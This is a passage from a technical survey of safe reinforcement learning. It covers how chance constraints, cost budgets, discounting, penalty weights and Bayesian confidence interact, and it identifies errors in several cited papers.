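Belzner and Wirsing state their requirement as a chance constraint. The policy should maximise expected return, provided that the total cost is zero with at least a given probability, which is 0.9 in the grid problem. They use the number of violations to train the policy, but in the final check they consider only whether each episode had any.

An appendix to the draft of their paper has a slip in how it expresses such requirements. It states that the probability of □φ lies in a set J exactly when the probability of "eventually not φ" lies outside J. The two probabilities add to 1, so the second should instead lie in the set of values 1 − x for x in J.

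If the requirement is at least 0.9, J lies between 0.9 and 1, so the probability of a violation should be at most 0.1. The draft's rule allows any probability below 0.9, so a policy only has to be safe more than 10% of the time. A policy that violates φ in half its episodes would pass.

The mistake is to treat negating a claim about an event's probability as if it were negating the event. "The probability of □φ is not in J" means that this probability lies outside J, but "eventually not φ" is the complement of □φ, so its probability is one minus that of □φ. A test with a requirement of 0.5 would probably miss the error, because the correct range for the probability of a violation is then "at most 0.5" and the draft's range is "below 0.5". The error doesn't affect the method in Belzner and Wirsing's main text, which estimates the probability of a zero total directly.

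### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Tracking the remaining budget, which Wachi and colleagues call η_h, turns a limit on an episode's total cost into a check at each step. Without discounting, the budget starts at the limit ξ and falls by the cost of each step. Since costs are non-negative, the total stays within ξ exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point.

In run D, the robot collides at s_2 and again at s_3. With a limit of 1, the budget is still 1 at s_2, which allows the first collision, but it is 0 at s_3, so the second collision exceeds the limit. Belzner and Wirsing's collision counter serves the same purpose but counts up instead of down.

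The survey's lemma stating this equivalence leaves out the cost of a step, because it compares the budget at step h with a sum of costs that ends at h − 1. If run D stopped at s_3, that sum would include only the first collision and equal 1, which is within the limit, but the second collision would exceed the remaining budget of 0. The printed equivalence would therefore fail. The proof correctly continues the sum to the last step, H.

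Wachi and colleagues then use the budget to argue that limits on individual steps can express any limit on a total. For expected costs, this is true only in a loose sense, because the limit at each step becomes the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy under test. Their definition of a step-by-step constraint uses limits that the designer fixes in advance, and fixed limits can't express every limit on a total. Suppose one policy has its whole expected cost of 0.45 at the first step, and another has it all at the last. Fixed limits that allow both would also allow a policy with 0.45 at each of those steps, for a total of 0.9.

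For almost-sure constraints, the limit depends on what has happened so far in the episode. As with requirements that need memory, the remedy is to add the missing information to the state, and Sauté RL does this by adding the remaining budget.

### Charging only for the first violation

If only the first violation in an episode costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the episode's total cost is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total therefore equals the probability of a violation. Policy A now has an expected cost of 0.01 and policy B 0.4, so a limit of 0.1 allows A and excludes B, as the chance constraint does.

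Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, set up the MDP so that no run's total cost can exceed 1. An agent that leaves the safe region enters a special state that costs 1, then moves on the next step to another state, where it stays forever at no cost. This turns the chance constraint into an ordinary limit on expected cost, which existing algorithms can handle.

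If an agent can return to safety after a violation, the state needs one extra bit to record whether a violation has already happened. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flag. It adds little to the size of the state, but the learner is no longer rewarded for reducing six violations to two. Mestres and colleagues found that training with a pass-or-fail constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse.

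Even an exact limit on the probability of a violation can produce odd behaviour, because the best policy may deliberately choose violations within that limit. Schmid and colleagues give a small example in which an agent must be safe at least 25% of the time. One action uses no energy, say, and always ends in a violation. The other uses one unit and is safe half the time. The acceptable policy that uses the least energy picks each action half the time, so it is safe in 25% of runs and uses half a unit on average. To save energy, the agent chooses an action that is certain to end in a violation in half its runs.

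Always choosing the second action would double the share of safe runs, and a safe run would still use one unit of energy. Schmid and colleagues therefore count only the energy used in safe runs. By this measure the safer policy is as good as the mixed one, so the agent no longer gains by failing.

They also simulate a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. Under the usual objective, the robot sometimes gives up to save effort and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Under their objective, it doesn't give up on purpose, and its successful deliveries have an average control cost of 19.7, compared with 21.8 under the usual one. The new objective makes sense if a violation is a crash, after which the remaining battery charge doesn't matter. If violations are reversible, such as a room that is briefly too warm, the energy used in runs with a violation still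 matters.

### Discounting makes late violations cheap

With a discount factor γ, the expected cost is the sum of γ^k × P(s_k violates φ) over all steps k. For any γ above zero, this sum is still zero only if violations have probability zero. When the sum is positive, however, it is no longer an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose policy B's single violation always comes in the last of the 50 states, s_49. Discounting with γ = 0.9 reduces its expected cost from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.9^49, or about 0.0023, but the policy still violates φ in 40% of episodes. In general, if the last state is s_n, the probability of a violation can be up to 1/γ^n times the discounted expected cost. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1.6 for 50 states and 150 for 500.

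Discounting can undermine even an almost-sure constraint. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.1 on the discounted total, a policy may violate φ once in every episode if it waits until s_22, because the violation then adds only 0.9^22, which is just under 0.1. Equivalently, the discounted form of the remaining budget is divided by γ after each step, so an unused budget of 0.1 grows to more than 1 by s_22, enough for one violation.

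Designers may still discount the cost because doing so keeps the sum finite on endless runs, and because many algorithms use a discount factor for the reward. Wachi and colleagues allow a separate factor for the cost, but the usual way of combining reward and cost into one objective requires the same factor for both. A designer who chooses γ to suit the reward may therefore change the safety requirement without noticing.

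*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of temporal logic with discounting in its definition. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1. For "always φ", the score is 1 if no state violates φ and 1 − γ^k if the first violation is at s_k, so the best policy delays an unavoidable failure for as long as it can. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at s_500 scores 0.993. It ranks above a policy that fails at s_0 in 1% of runs and never in the others, which scores 0.99 on average.

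Combining goals can give stranger results. Suppose the requirement is "always φ and eventually home", but the home cell is unsafe, so no run can satisfy it. In the discounted version, a run that reaches home at step k scores the smaller of 1 − γ^k and γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this score is highest at k = 69, so the best policy stays safe for 69 steps and then enters the unsafe home cell.

In return, this logic avoids the problem of the two rooms, one of which has a floor with a tiny chance of giving way. A failure in the distant future barely changes the score, so the learner loses little by choosing the wrong room. Alur, Bastani and colleagues give an algorithm with a PAC guarantee, but the guarantee is about the score. A policy can score close to the best possible and still violate φ eventually with probability 1.

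### A weighted average over horizons

A discounted cost is easier to interpret if only the first violation has a cost. Wagener and colleagues show that the expected discounted cost is then a weighted average of the probabilities of a violation within different lengths of time.

If the first violation is at s_k, its discounted cost is γ^k. This can be written as a sum:

γ^k = (1 − γ) × (γ^k + γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …).

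The terms correspond to the horizons k, k+1, k+2 and so on, which are the ones long enough to include the violation. Let P_h be the probability of a violation somewhere from s_0 to s_h. Averaging over all runs gives

expected discounted cost = (1 − γ) × (P_0 + γP_1 + γ²P_2 + …).

The weights add up to 1 and shrink as the horizon grows. We can therefore treat the run as stopping after each state with probability 1 − γ. The discounted cost is then the probability that a violation occurs before the run stops. With γ = 0.99, the average run has 100 states, but half of the runs stop by s_68.

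Wagener and colleagues' main text and appendix differ by one step. In the main text, the stretch for horizon h ends at s_(h−1), so the first stretch is empty and always counts as safe. If a policy always starts in an unsafe state and γ is 0.99, the weighted average is then 0.99, while the discounted cost is 1. The proof in the appendix includes s_h, which makes the two exactly equal. At this γ, leaving out s_h changes the average by only 1%.

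A limit on expected discounted cost only weakly constrains the chance of a violation over long horizons. If that cost is at most 0.05, the probability of a violation by s_h is at most 0.05/γ^h. A policy reaches this bound if all its violations occur at s_h.

| Horizon h | Highest possible P_h, γ = 0.99 | Highest possible P_h, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 14% | 5.5% |
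| 200 | 37% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 100% | 6.8% |

A policy that crashes at s_300 in every run meets the limit when γ = 0.99. A designer who has to discount should therefore choose γ to suit the length of the task, since a value that works well for 50 steps may guarantee nothing for 300.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) also treats the discounting of rewards as a random stopping time. Its formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ, because it uses the probability that a run stops at exactly step t when it should use the probability that the run lasts at least that long. With a reward of 1 per state and γ = 0.99, the average total should be 100, the average number of states, but the formula gives 1. The extra factor doesn't change which policy is best, because it scales all rewards equally, but it would matter if someone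 used the formula to set a limit on cost.

### A threshold of δ/(T+1)

Paternain and colleagues also show how to obtain a chance constraint from a sum over states. Suppose an episode has T+1 charged states and the designer accepts a violation probability of δ. If the probability of being unsafe, averaged over those states, is at most δ/(T+1), then the separate probabilities add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of any violation during the episode is at most δ.

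With 50 states and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.002. Policy B's average is 0.008, so it correctly fails. Policy A's average is 0.01, so it fails too, although only 1% of its episodes contain a violation. Any policy that violates φ in at most 0.2% of episodes always passes. Between 0.2% and 10%, whether a policy passes depends on how many violating states each bad episode has.

For discounted costs, Paternain and colleagues can guarantee safety only up to a time T that the designer chooses. To guarantee that the probability of a violation in any state up to s_T is at most δ, they need the expected discounted number of violations to be at most δ × γ^T. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and T = 499, this limit is about 0.0007.

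Mestres and colleagues used the same threshold to train walking and flying robots. They build it into the cost by subtracting δ/(T+1) from the cost of every state, which is why their safe states have a negative cost, and they require the expected total to be at most zero. A total of zero therefore no longer marks a clean episode. With δ = 0.1 and no discounting, a clean episode totals −0.1 and an episode with a single violation totals 0.9, so nine clean episodes and one with a violation average exactly zero. This is intentional, because the designer allowed one bad episode in ten.

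Discounting upsets this balance because safe states early in the episode count for more than a violation near the end. In Mestres and colleagues' experiments, γ is 0.99 and an episode lasts ten seconds. The walking robot makes 50 decisions per second, so its episodes have 500 states. With δ = 0.1, each state's reduction is 0.0002, and the discounted reductions add up to about 0.020. A single violation at s_400 adds only 0.018. A policy that violates φ once, at s_400, in every episode would therefore have a negative expected total and meet the constraint.

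Mestres and colleagues account for this with a factor κ, the average of 1/γ^k over the charged states. They prove that the constraint keeps the probability of a violation to at most δ × κ. For 50 states, κ is about 1.3, so an allowance δ of 10% gives a bound of 13%. For 500 states, κ is about 30, and the same allowance gives a bound of 300%, which is uninformative. For their drone, which makes 100 decisions per second, κ is above 2,000. They acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

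Dividing the threshold by κ restores the guarantee. For 500 states, the reduction per state falls from 0.0002 to about 0.0000067. The expected discounted number of violations must then be at most δ × γ^T, the limit Paternain and colleagues derived. This limit is very strict for early violations. The designer accepts a violation in 10% of episodes, but a policy that commits violations only in the first state may do so in only 0.07% of episodes.

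The training program that Mestres and colleagues describe probably gives late violations more weight than the formula does. It cuts the robots' experience into segments of 24 or 32 steps, computes the discounted cost from each state to the end of its segment, and averages the results. A violation at s_400 is therefore discounted over at most 31 steps. If the segments cover all stages of an episode equally, it has about the same weight as a violation at s_4. The constraint is then close to the undiscounted one, for which the threshold of δ/(T+1) is correct.

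### Eventual discounting

On an endless run, a designer can also keep the discount factor but apply it only at certain steps. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) introduced this idea for tasks in which an agent must visit an accepting state of an automaton again and again. Each visit earns a reward of 1, and future rewards are multiplied by γ after each visit but not after the steps in between.

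Their example shows why ordinary discounting fails. Plan 1 always succeeds and visits an accepting state every second step. Plan 2 succeeds with probability, say, 0.6, and when it does, it visits an accepting state at every step. With γ = 0.9, ordinary discounting gives plan 1 a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and plan 2 a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The learner picks plan 2 for its more frequent visits, even though it fails 40% of the time. Under eventual discounting the values are 10 and 6, so the learner picks plan 1.

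By Voloshin and colleagues' formula, ordinary discounting misleads the learner only if plan 2's chance of success is above 1/(1 + γ). This threshold is 0.526 here and approaches one half only as γ approaches 1, so the formula contradicts their statement that any chance above one half is enough, whatever γ is.

They also prove that the new value, multiplied by 1 − γ, differs from the probability of success by at most ln(1/γ) times the average number of accepting visits in failed runs. This term bounds the error from runs in which the agent earns reward for a few visits and then gets stuck. With γ = 0.99 and an average of five such visits, the error is at most about 0.05.

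For safety, the error disappears. Goodall and Belardinelli's recurring penalty, with discounting only after the violation, is eventual discounting applied to a monitor. A run either never enters the monitor's "violated" state or never leaves it, so its total is either 0 or 1/(1 − γ), and the expected cost is exactly P(violation)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 on the expected cost is the same as a limit of 5% on the probability of a violation. (One sentence in their paper says that minimising this cost maximises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the result that follows makes clear that they mean "minimises".)

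If the program stops adding costs when a training episode ends, late violations will again add little cost. With γ = 0.99 and a last state of s_50, a violation at s_10 would total about 34 and one at s_50 only 1. Since the cost of staying in the violated state forever is known, the program can instead add all of it, 1/(1 − γ) = 100, at the first violation and nothing afterwards. This is the one-time charge again, multiplied by a constant.

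Because this cost tracks the probability of a violation exactly, it is just as sensitive to tiny risks. In the two-room example, the safe room has an expected cost of 0 and the faulty one 1/(1 − γ), however small the chance that the floor gives way at each step. The learner therefore faces the same obstacle to a PAC guarantee that Alur, Bastani and colleagues avoid by giving later failures less weight. In episodes of fixed length, the designer doesn't have to choose between the exact probability and a PAC guarantee, because an undiscounted cost for the first violation gives that probability and the learner can tell whether a violation has occurred after a fixed number of steps.

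## How large must the penalty be?

A cost can record every violation correctly and still have no effect on a learner that maximises reward alone. The simplest way to make the learner take account of it is to subtract it from the reward and maximise the expected value of

R − λC.

Here R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels out.

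Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The risky route earns 1 more than the safe one but leads to a collision, penalized by λ, in one episode out of 100. Its average advantage is 1 − 0.01λ, so the robot takes it whenever λ is below 100. The routes tie at 100, and the safe route is better only when λ is higher. Even a penalty of 50, which might look severe next to a gain of 1, is too small to make the robot choose the safe route.

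### A threshold for finite problems

The same comparison works for any MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded episode length, as long as some policy has zero expected cost. For a fixed λ, R − λC is a sum of per-step rewards, so some deterministic policy maximises it. There are finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those whose actions depend on the step number.

Let V be the highest expected return of any zero-cost policy. A policy π with expected return R_π and a positive expected cost C_π scores less than V exactly when

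λ > (R_π − V) / C_π.

The ratio on the right is the extra reward that the unsafe policy gains per unit of cost. The threshold is the largest such ratio, which is finite because the list of policies is finite. Any λ above it makes every optimal policy safe, and raising λ further doesn't change which safe policy is best. The same threshold works for randomised policies. A robot that takes the risky route once in 1,000 episodes gains 0.001 on average and has an expected cost of 0.00001, so its ratio is still 100.

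The designer usually can't calculate the threshold, because it depends on the transition probabilities. On the five-by-five grid, suppose a shortcut saves one step and leads to a collision only if the obstacle makes five particular moves in a row. The probability of that is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, so λ must exceed 3,125. If a collision requires six such moves, λ must exceed 15,625.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a penalty that is always large enough. They train a program that switches a vehicle between an experimental controller and a cautious one. For a deterministic system with n states and rewards between 0 and r_max, they charge

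r_max / (γ^n (1 − γ))

at every step in an unsafe state. A deterministic policy without memory that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because a run that repeats a state loops forever. The discounted penalty is then larger than r_max/(1 − γ), the most reward that any run can earn. Every unsafe policy therefore has a negative total and every safe one doesn't, so if even the best total is negative, no safe policy exists.

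For random environments, they also divide by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. With 625 states, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the deterministic formula gives about 53,000. If the least likely move at each step has a probability of 0.2, as on the grid, their worst-case estimate rises to about 10^441, which exceeds the limit of the standard computer format for decimal numbers (near 10^308). In their experiments, they replace n with the maximum episode length, which gives penalties of roughly 420 for 150 steps and 1,500 for 400.

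### When no penalty is large enough

The derivation requires a largest ratio, and there may not be one if a robot can choose any speed. Suppose driving at speed x, between 0 and 1, earns x more than standing still and causes a collision with probability x². The ratio is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. For a given λ, the robot maximises x − λx² by choosing x = 1/(2λ). It collides on average once in 40,000 episodes with λ = 100, and once in 4 million with λ = 1,000. A larger penalty makes the robot safer, but no finite penalty makes it stand still.

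No threshold exists when the risk shrinks faster than the gain. Small risks alone don't cause this problem. If the probability of a collision were x/100, the ratio of gain to risk would be 100 at every speed, and any λ above 100 would stop the robot.

In a deterministic system, a policy either fails from a given start or it doesn't, so risks can't become arbitrarily small. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that such systems have a finite penalty threshold even when states and actions are continuous, provided that rewards are bounded and that failure comes within a fixed time once it is unavoidable. It also proves that any larger penalty gives the best safe policy.

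Massiani and colleagues' proof doesn't cover neural networks. Changing a network's estimate for an unsafe state also shifts its estimates for safe ones, so the penalty can affect states it shouldn't. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

### Late failures need larger penalties

With discounting, a penalty that arrives k steps after the fatal decision has only γ^k of its full weight. Thomas, Luo and Ma allow for this through H*, the number of steps within which any irrecoverable state leads to a violation. In their construction, an agent that violates φ stays in the unsafe state forever and loses C at every step. An unsafe action can therefore earn at most r_max per step until the violation and −C afterwards, while a safe one can always lead to at least r_min per step. From this they derive the condition

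C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

The exponent should be H* + 1, because the proof omits the step that leads into the irrecoverable state. If γ = 0.5, H* = 1 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the printed condition allows C = 2. An agent can then earn 1 for entering the irrecoverable state and 0.5 for the next step, then incur penalties that add up to 2 × (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1. Its total is 0.5, more than a safe agent that earns nothing.

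For the car that can be nine steps from an unavoidable crash, with rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected condition gives these minimum penalties:

| γ | Penalty per step | Discounted total, counted from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

At γ = 0.99, the value that Thomas, Luo and Ma use, the correction adds only about 0.01 to the penalty per step.

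Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth. If one event makes another unavoidable, they recommend penalising the earlier one. For the car, this means adding the penalty when it can no longer stop in time, rather than when it reaches the wall.

They also show how much the required penalty depends on the reward, using a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With γ = 0.6 and a reward of 1 only for resting at the target point, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while on course for failure. A reward that instead discourages high speed and the use of thrusters needs a penalty of 136, because it makes some safe states unattractive.

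### When crashing saves time

Suppose a robot gets −1 per step, is 40 steps from home, and can crash at once. If a crash ends the episode with a penalty of λ, driving home totals −40 and crashing totals −λ, so crashing is better whenever λ is below 40. (This assumes the penalty replaces the reward for the last step. If the robot also gets the usual −1, the threshold is 39.) A penalty of 10 would look large enough in tests that start five steps from home but would be too small at 40 steps.

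Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, illustrate the trap with a chain of four states. The unsafe end state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. Without randomness, and with −1 per step, the agent heads for the unsafe state unless entering it costs more than 2. They propose a general penalty of

(r_max − r_min) × D / K.

D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to finish, and K measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. In the chain, D = 2 and K = 1, so the formula gives exactly 2. If the agent's choices change the chance of a safe ending by only 0.01, the penalty is 100 times as large.

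As written, K is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, so it is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then divides by zero. The minimum should cover only pairs that differ in safety. The theorem also states that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy for every reward function, which is too strong. For example, an agent that loses 1 per step needs no penalty if the goal is closer than the unsafe state.

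Since D and K are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training as the difference between the highest and lowest values that the learner has assigned to any state. The penalty then adapts to the task, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

The penalty needed also depends on discounting. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf gets −1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gets +1 per second during a one-second fall. With almost no discounting, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed about 6, to outweigh the 5 points the robot saves by not driving and the 1 point it gains by falling. If discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.2 seconds, the threshold rises to 59, because the penalty comes after the fall and is heavily discounted by then. The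 threshold is lowest, at about 4.2, when the same shrinkage takes roughly 1.5 seconds.

Designers can remove the trap by letting the episode continue after a crash, as on Belzner and Wirsing's grid, or by adding the step penalties that the crash avoids to the crash penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma's endless penalty has a similar effect. Another common remedy is an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before a failure. On the grid, a bonus of 1 would cancel the −1 per step, leaving the robot no reason to hurry home, and a bonus of 2 would reward it for delaying. Thomas, Luo and Ma removed this bonus from their walking-robot tasks so that the reward would not already encode the safety requirement.

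### Letting the algorithm find λ

The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training. To keep the expected cost at or below a limit d, the program works with the objective

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and repeats the following steps:

1. Run some episodes and improve the policy for R − λC, with λ fixed.
2. Calculate the average cost of the episodes.
3. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

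In the two-route example, suppose that d = 0.005, η = 1,000, λ starts at 0, and the robot always finds the best route for the current λ. At first it takes the risky route, with an expected cost of 0.01, so λ rises by 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 5 per round and reaches 100 after 20 rounds. If the robot takes the risky route in a tie, λ rises to 105, the robot switches to the safe route, λ falls back to 100, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle, the robot takes the risky route half the time and has an average expected cost of 0.005, as required. But each round's policy is either always risky or always safe, so a designer who saves only the last one may get a policy with twice the permitted cost.

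No fixed λ reliably produces the half-and-half policy. Below 100 the robot always takes the risky route, and above 100 it never does. At exactly 100 the half-and-half policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always taking the risky route. Massiani and colleagues conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are poorly suited to limits that allow some risk.

Thomas, Luo and Ma face the same difficulty in an appendix. They look for a penalty C that makes every action with a risk below p better than every action with a risk of p or more. For rewards between 0 and 1, their condition requires C × (qγ^H − p) to exceed a positive number, where q is the smallest chance that one of the riskier actions leads to a violation within H steps. They note that q can't be larger than p, which makes qγ^H − p negative, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition. The approach could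 still work if no action had a risk close to p.

With a limit of d = 0, λ never falls, because the average cost is never below 0. In the example, λ rises by 10 per round and stops at 110, once the robot has switched to the safe route for good. Real programs estimate the cost from a sample, which adds noise. If each round has 100 episodes, 37% of rounds on the risky route have no collisions. In those rounds, λ stays the same if d = 0 but falls by 5 if d = 0.005, even though the true cost is twice that limit.

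### A penalty weight that can't exceed 1

Belzner and Wirsing begin with R − λC, where λ can be any positive number. They then rewrite it, "without loss of generality", as

R − (1 − λ)C, with λ between 0 and 1.

But this does lose generality, because the penalty weight is now 1 − λ, which is always below 1. In the two-route example, the risky route gains 1 and loses less than 0.01 on average, so the robot takes it whatever λ is. On the grid, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a collision would be worthwhile if it saved even one step. The designer could compensate by counting each violation as more than 100, as the main text allows, but the appendix counts every violation as 1.

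Their algorithm uses a different objective,

λR − (1 − λ)C.

Dividing λR − (1 − λ)C by λ gives R − ((1 − λ)/λ)C, so the penalty weight is (1 − λ)/λ. This weight is 1 at λ = 0.5 and 999 at λ = 0.001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0. The two-route example needs a λ below 1/101. Here λ weights the reward, so a smaller λ makes the learner more cautious, which is the reverse of the usual convention. Belzner and Wirsing set λ according to how confident the learner is that it meets the requirement.

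The full training procedure also rescales returns and costs. For each group of 20 policy variants it tries, it subtracts the average return and divides by the standard deviation, then does the same for costs. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5 and the costs one of 0.5, then at λ = 0.5 a collision counts as much as ten steps. Multiplying every cost by 100 therefore has no effect on training. The printed formula divides by zero if all 20 variants have the same cost, for example when none collides, so a working program needs a rule for that case.

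### When some violations are unavoidable

If no policy in a finite MDP has zero cost, the earlier derivation still works with C_π replaced by the policy's expected cost minus the lowest possible expected cost. When λ is above the resulting threshold, the learner minimises expected cost first and uses reward only to choose among the policies with the lowest expected cost.

With 0/1 costs, the learner therefore minimises the expected number of violating states, not the chance of any violation. Given only policies A and B from the earlier comparison, it would choose B even though B violates φ in 40% of episodes, because A's rare violations last so long. Raising λ strengthens this preference.

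Penalizing only the first violation reverses the choice. Thomas, Luo and Ma get the same effect by ending the episode at the first violation, so the count is always 0 or 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also end episodes there, and define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending. But ending the episode brings back the termination trap, so the penalty must also outweigh what the agent gains by skipping the remaining steps.

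A finite MDP always has a policy with the lowest possible risk, even on endless runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) uses this fact and calls a policy "safety-optimal" if it minimises the chance of ever reaching a bad state, whatever the starting state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that minimising their recurring cost produces a maximally safe policy. Since their backup policy learns from this cost alone, they don't have to choose λ.

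### Learning from 0/1 costs

A 0/1 cost stays at zero until the agent enters an unsafe state, so learning from it "requires the agent to visit numerous unsafe states", according to Northeastern University's *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. The paper proposes using knowledge of the task to measure the risk near those states too.

In the two-route example with λ = 110, the risky route is worse by only 0.1 on average, but a single collision changes an episode's total by 110. The learner needs about 12,000 trips on the risky route before the typical error in its estimate falls to 0.1. With λ = 1,000, the average difference is 9, and the typical error falls to 9 after about 120 trips. A penalty just above the threshold is therefore enough in theory, but learning from it can be very slow.

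Very large penalties cause other problems. If a neural network's estimates are off by 1% of a penalty of 1,000, the error is as large as the reward for ten steps. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical trouble, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues find that large penalties lengthen training. Thomas, Luo and Ma report that a larger C reduces violations but slows the rise in reward.

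Graded costs give earlier warning, but they also change the threshold for λ. If a light scrape has a cost of 0.01 and always saves one step, the learner avoids it only when λ is above 100, whereas with a 0/1 cost λ would only need to be above 1. Costs for near misses have the opposite effect, and can make the robot avoid states that satisfy φ. If passing too close to an obstacle has a cost of 0.5 and λ is 110, the penalty for one near miss equals that of 55 steps, so the robot will take a detour of up to 54 steps to avoid it. Capping the near-miss cost at 0.01 reduces the penalty to the equivalent of 1.1 steps.

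Thomas, Luo and Ma propose a way to keep the 0/1 cost while reducing real accidents. Their program learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to generate short simulated runs, in which the learner can violate φ harmlessly. The method works only as well as the model predicts, and the model learns from real data, which at first come from random actions.

When real violations have serious consequences, a graded penalty during training is probably worth the distortion, as long as the designer still judges the finished policy by whether its episodes satisfy φ.

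### Constraints with no best policy

A sufficient penalty is useful only if a best safe policy exists. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2024) shows that for some requirements there isn't one. In its example, an agent must reach a goal with probability 1. It can move back and forth between two states, earning 1 on every second step, or go to the goal, where it stays forever and earns nothing.

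With γ = 0.9, an agent earns 0.9 if it makes one round trip before leaving for the goal, 3.09 if it makes five and 4.67 if it makes twenty. The total approaches 4.74 as the number of trips grows, but only an agent that travels back and forth forever earns that much, and it never reaches the goal. Every policy that meets the requirement therefore earns less than another that meets it but leaves later.

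Zeitler and colleagues prove that an algorithm can still get as close to the limit as the designer likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The policy can count its trips and leave after a fixed number, or it can use no memory and leave with a small probability each time it returns to the start. If that probability is 1%, the memoryless policy earns 4.50.

The result applies to "eventually" and "again and again", but not to "always φ". Miller and colleagues prove that if any policies in a finite MDP satisfy "always φ" with probability 1, one of them has the highest discounted reward among them and needs neither memory nor randomness. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for episodes of fixed length. In its proof, each state from which the agent can remain safe has a finite, nonempty set of actions that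 never lead out of such states, so the policy can take the best one. Adding a deadline to "reach the goal" makes it a safety property too, and a best policy then exists if some policy is certain to meet the deadline.

With continuous positions, even "always φ" can lack a best policy. In the particle problem, the agent earns more the closer it stays to the particle. If φ required a distance of more than 0.1, 0.101 would be better than 0.11, 0.1001 would be better still, and no permitted distance would be best. Belzner and Wirsing's φ requires a distance of at least 0.1, so the agent is allowed to be exactly 0.1 away.

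## What have experiments shown?

A total cost of zero means that an episode satisfies □φ, so each test episode gives a yes-or-no result. Belzner and Wirsing use these results to decide how much weight to give safety during training and to check the policy afterwards. Both times, they ask how confident a designer can be that the policy's true share of episodes satisfying □φ is high enough, because a high share in a small sample may be luck.

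### From clean episodes to confidence

Let p be the unknown probability that an episode under a given policy has no violation. Belzner and Wirsing start by treating all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s episodes without a violation and v episodes with one, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^v. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1, which narrows as the number of episodes grows. The confidence c that the policy meets a required rate r is the share of the area under the distribution's curve that lies to the right of r.

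If no episode has had a violation, the formula is short:

c = 1 − r^(s+1).

Belzner and Wirsing ask for 98% confidence, so r^(s+1) may be at most 0.02.

| Required rate r | Clean episodes needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 3,910 |

To support a rate of 0.9, a policy needs 37 clean episodes if it has no bad ones and 54 if it has one. For r = 1, the formula gives a confidence of 0 however many clean episodes there are, so the method can support a claim of "nearly always" but not one of "always".

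### How confidence sets the penalty weight

During training, the program makes 20 randomly altered copies of the current policy, a small neural network, and runs one episode with each. It updates s and v, recalculates c, and sets

λ = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02.

The objective weights return by λ and cost by 1 − λ. When the confidence c is below 98%, the learner is trained only to reduce violations. At 99%, return and cost have equal weight, and as c approaches 100%, almost all the weight is on return.

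Suppose the required rate is 0.85 and all 20 episodes in the first round are clean. The confidence is 96.7%, so λ is still 0. After a second clean round, the confidence is 99.9% and λ rises to 0.94.

The counts have to carry over from round to round because 20 clean episodes alone can never give 98% confidence. The printed pseudocode carries over s, the number of clean episodes, but each round it adds 20 − s to v, the number of violations, as if s covered only the latest 20 episodes. After two clean rounds, v would be −20, so a working program has to count violations directly.

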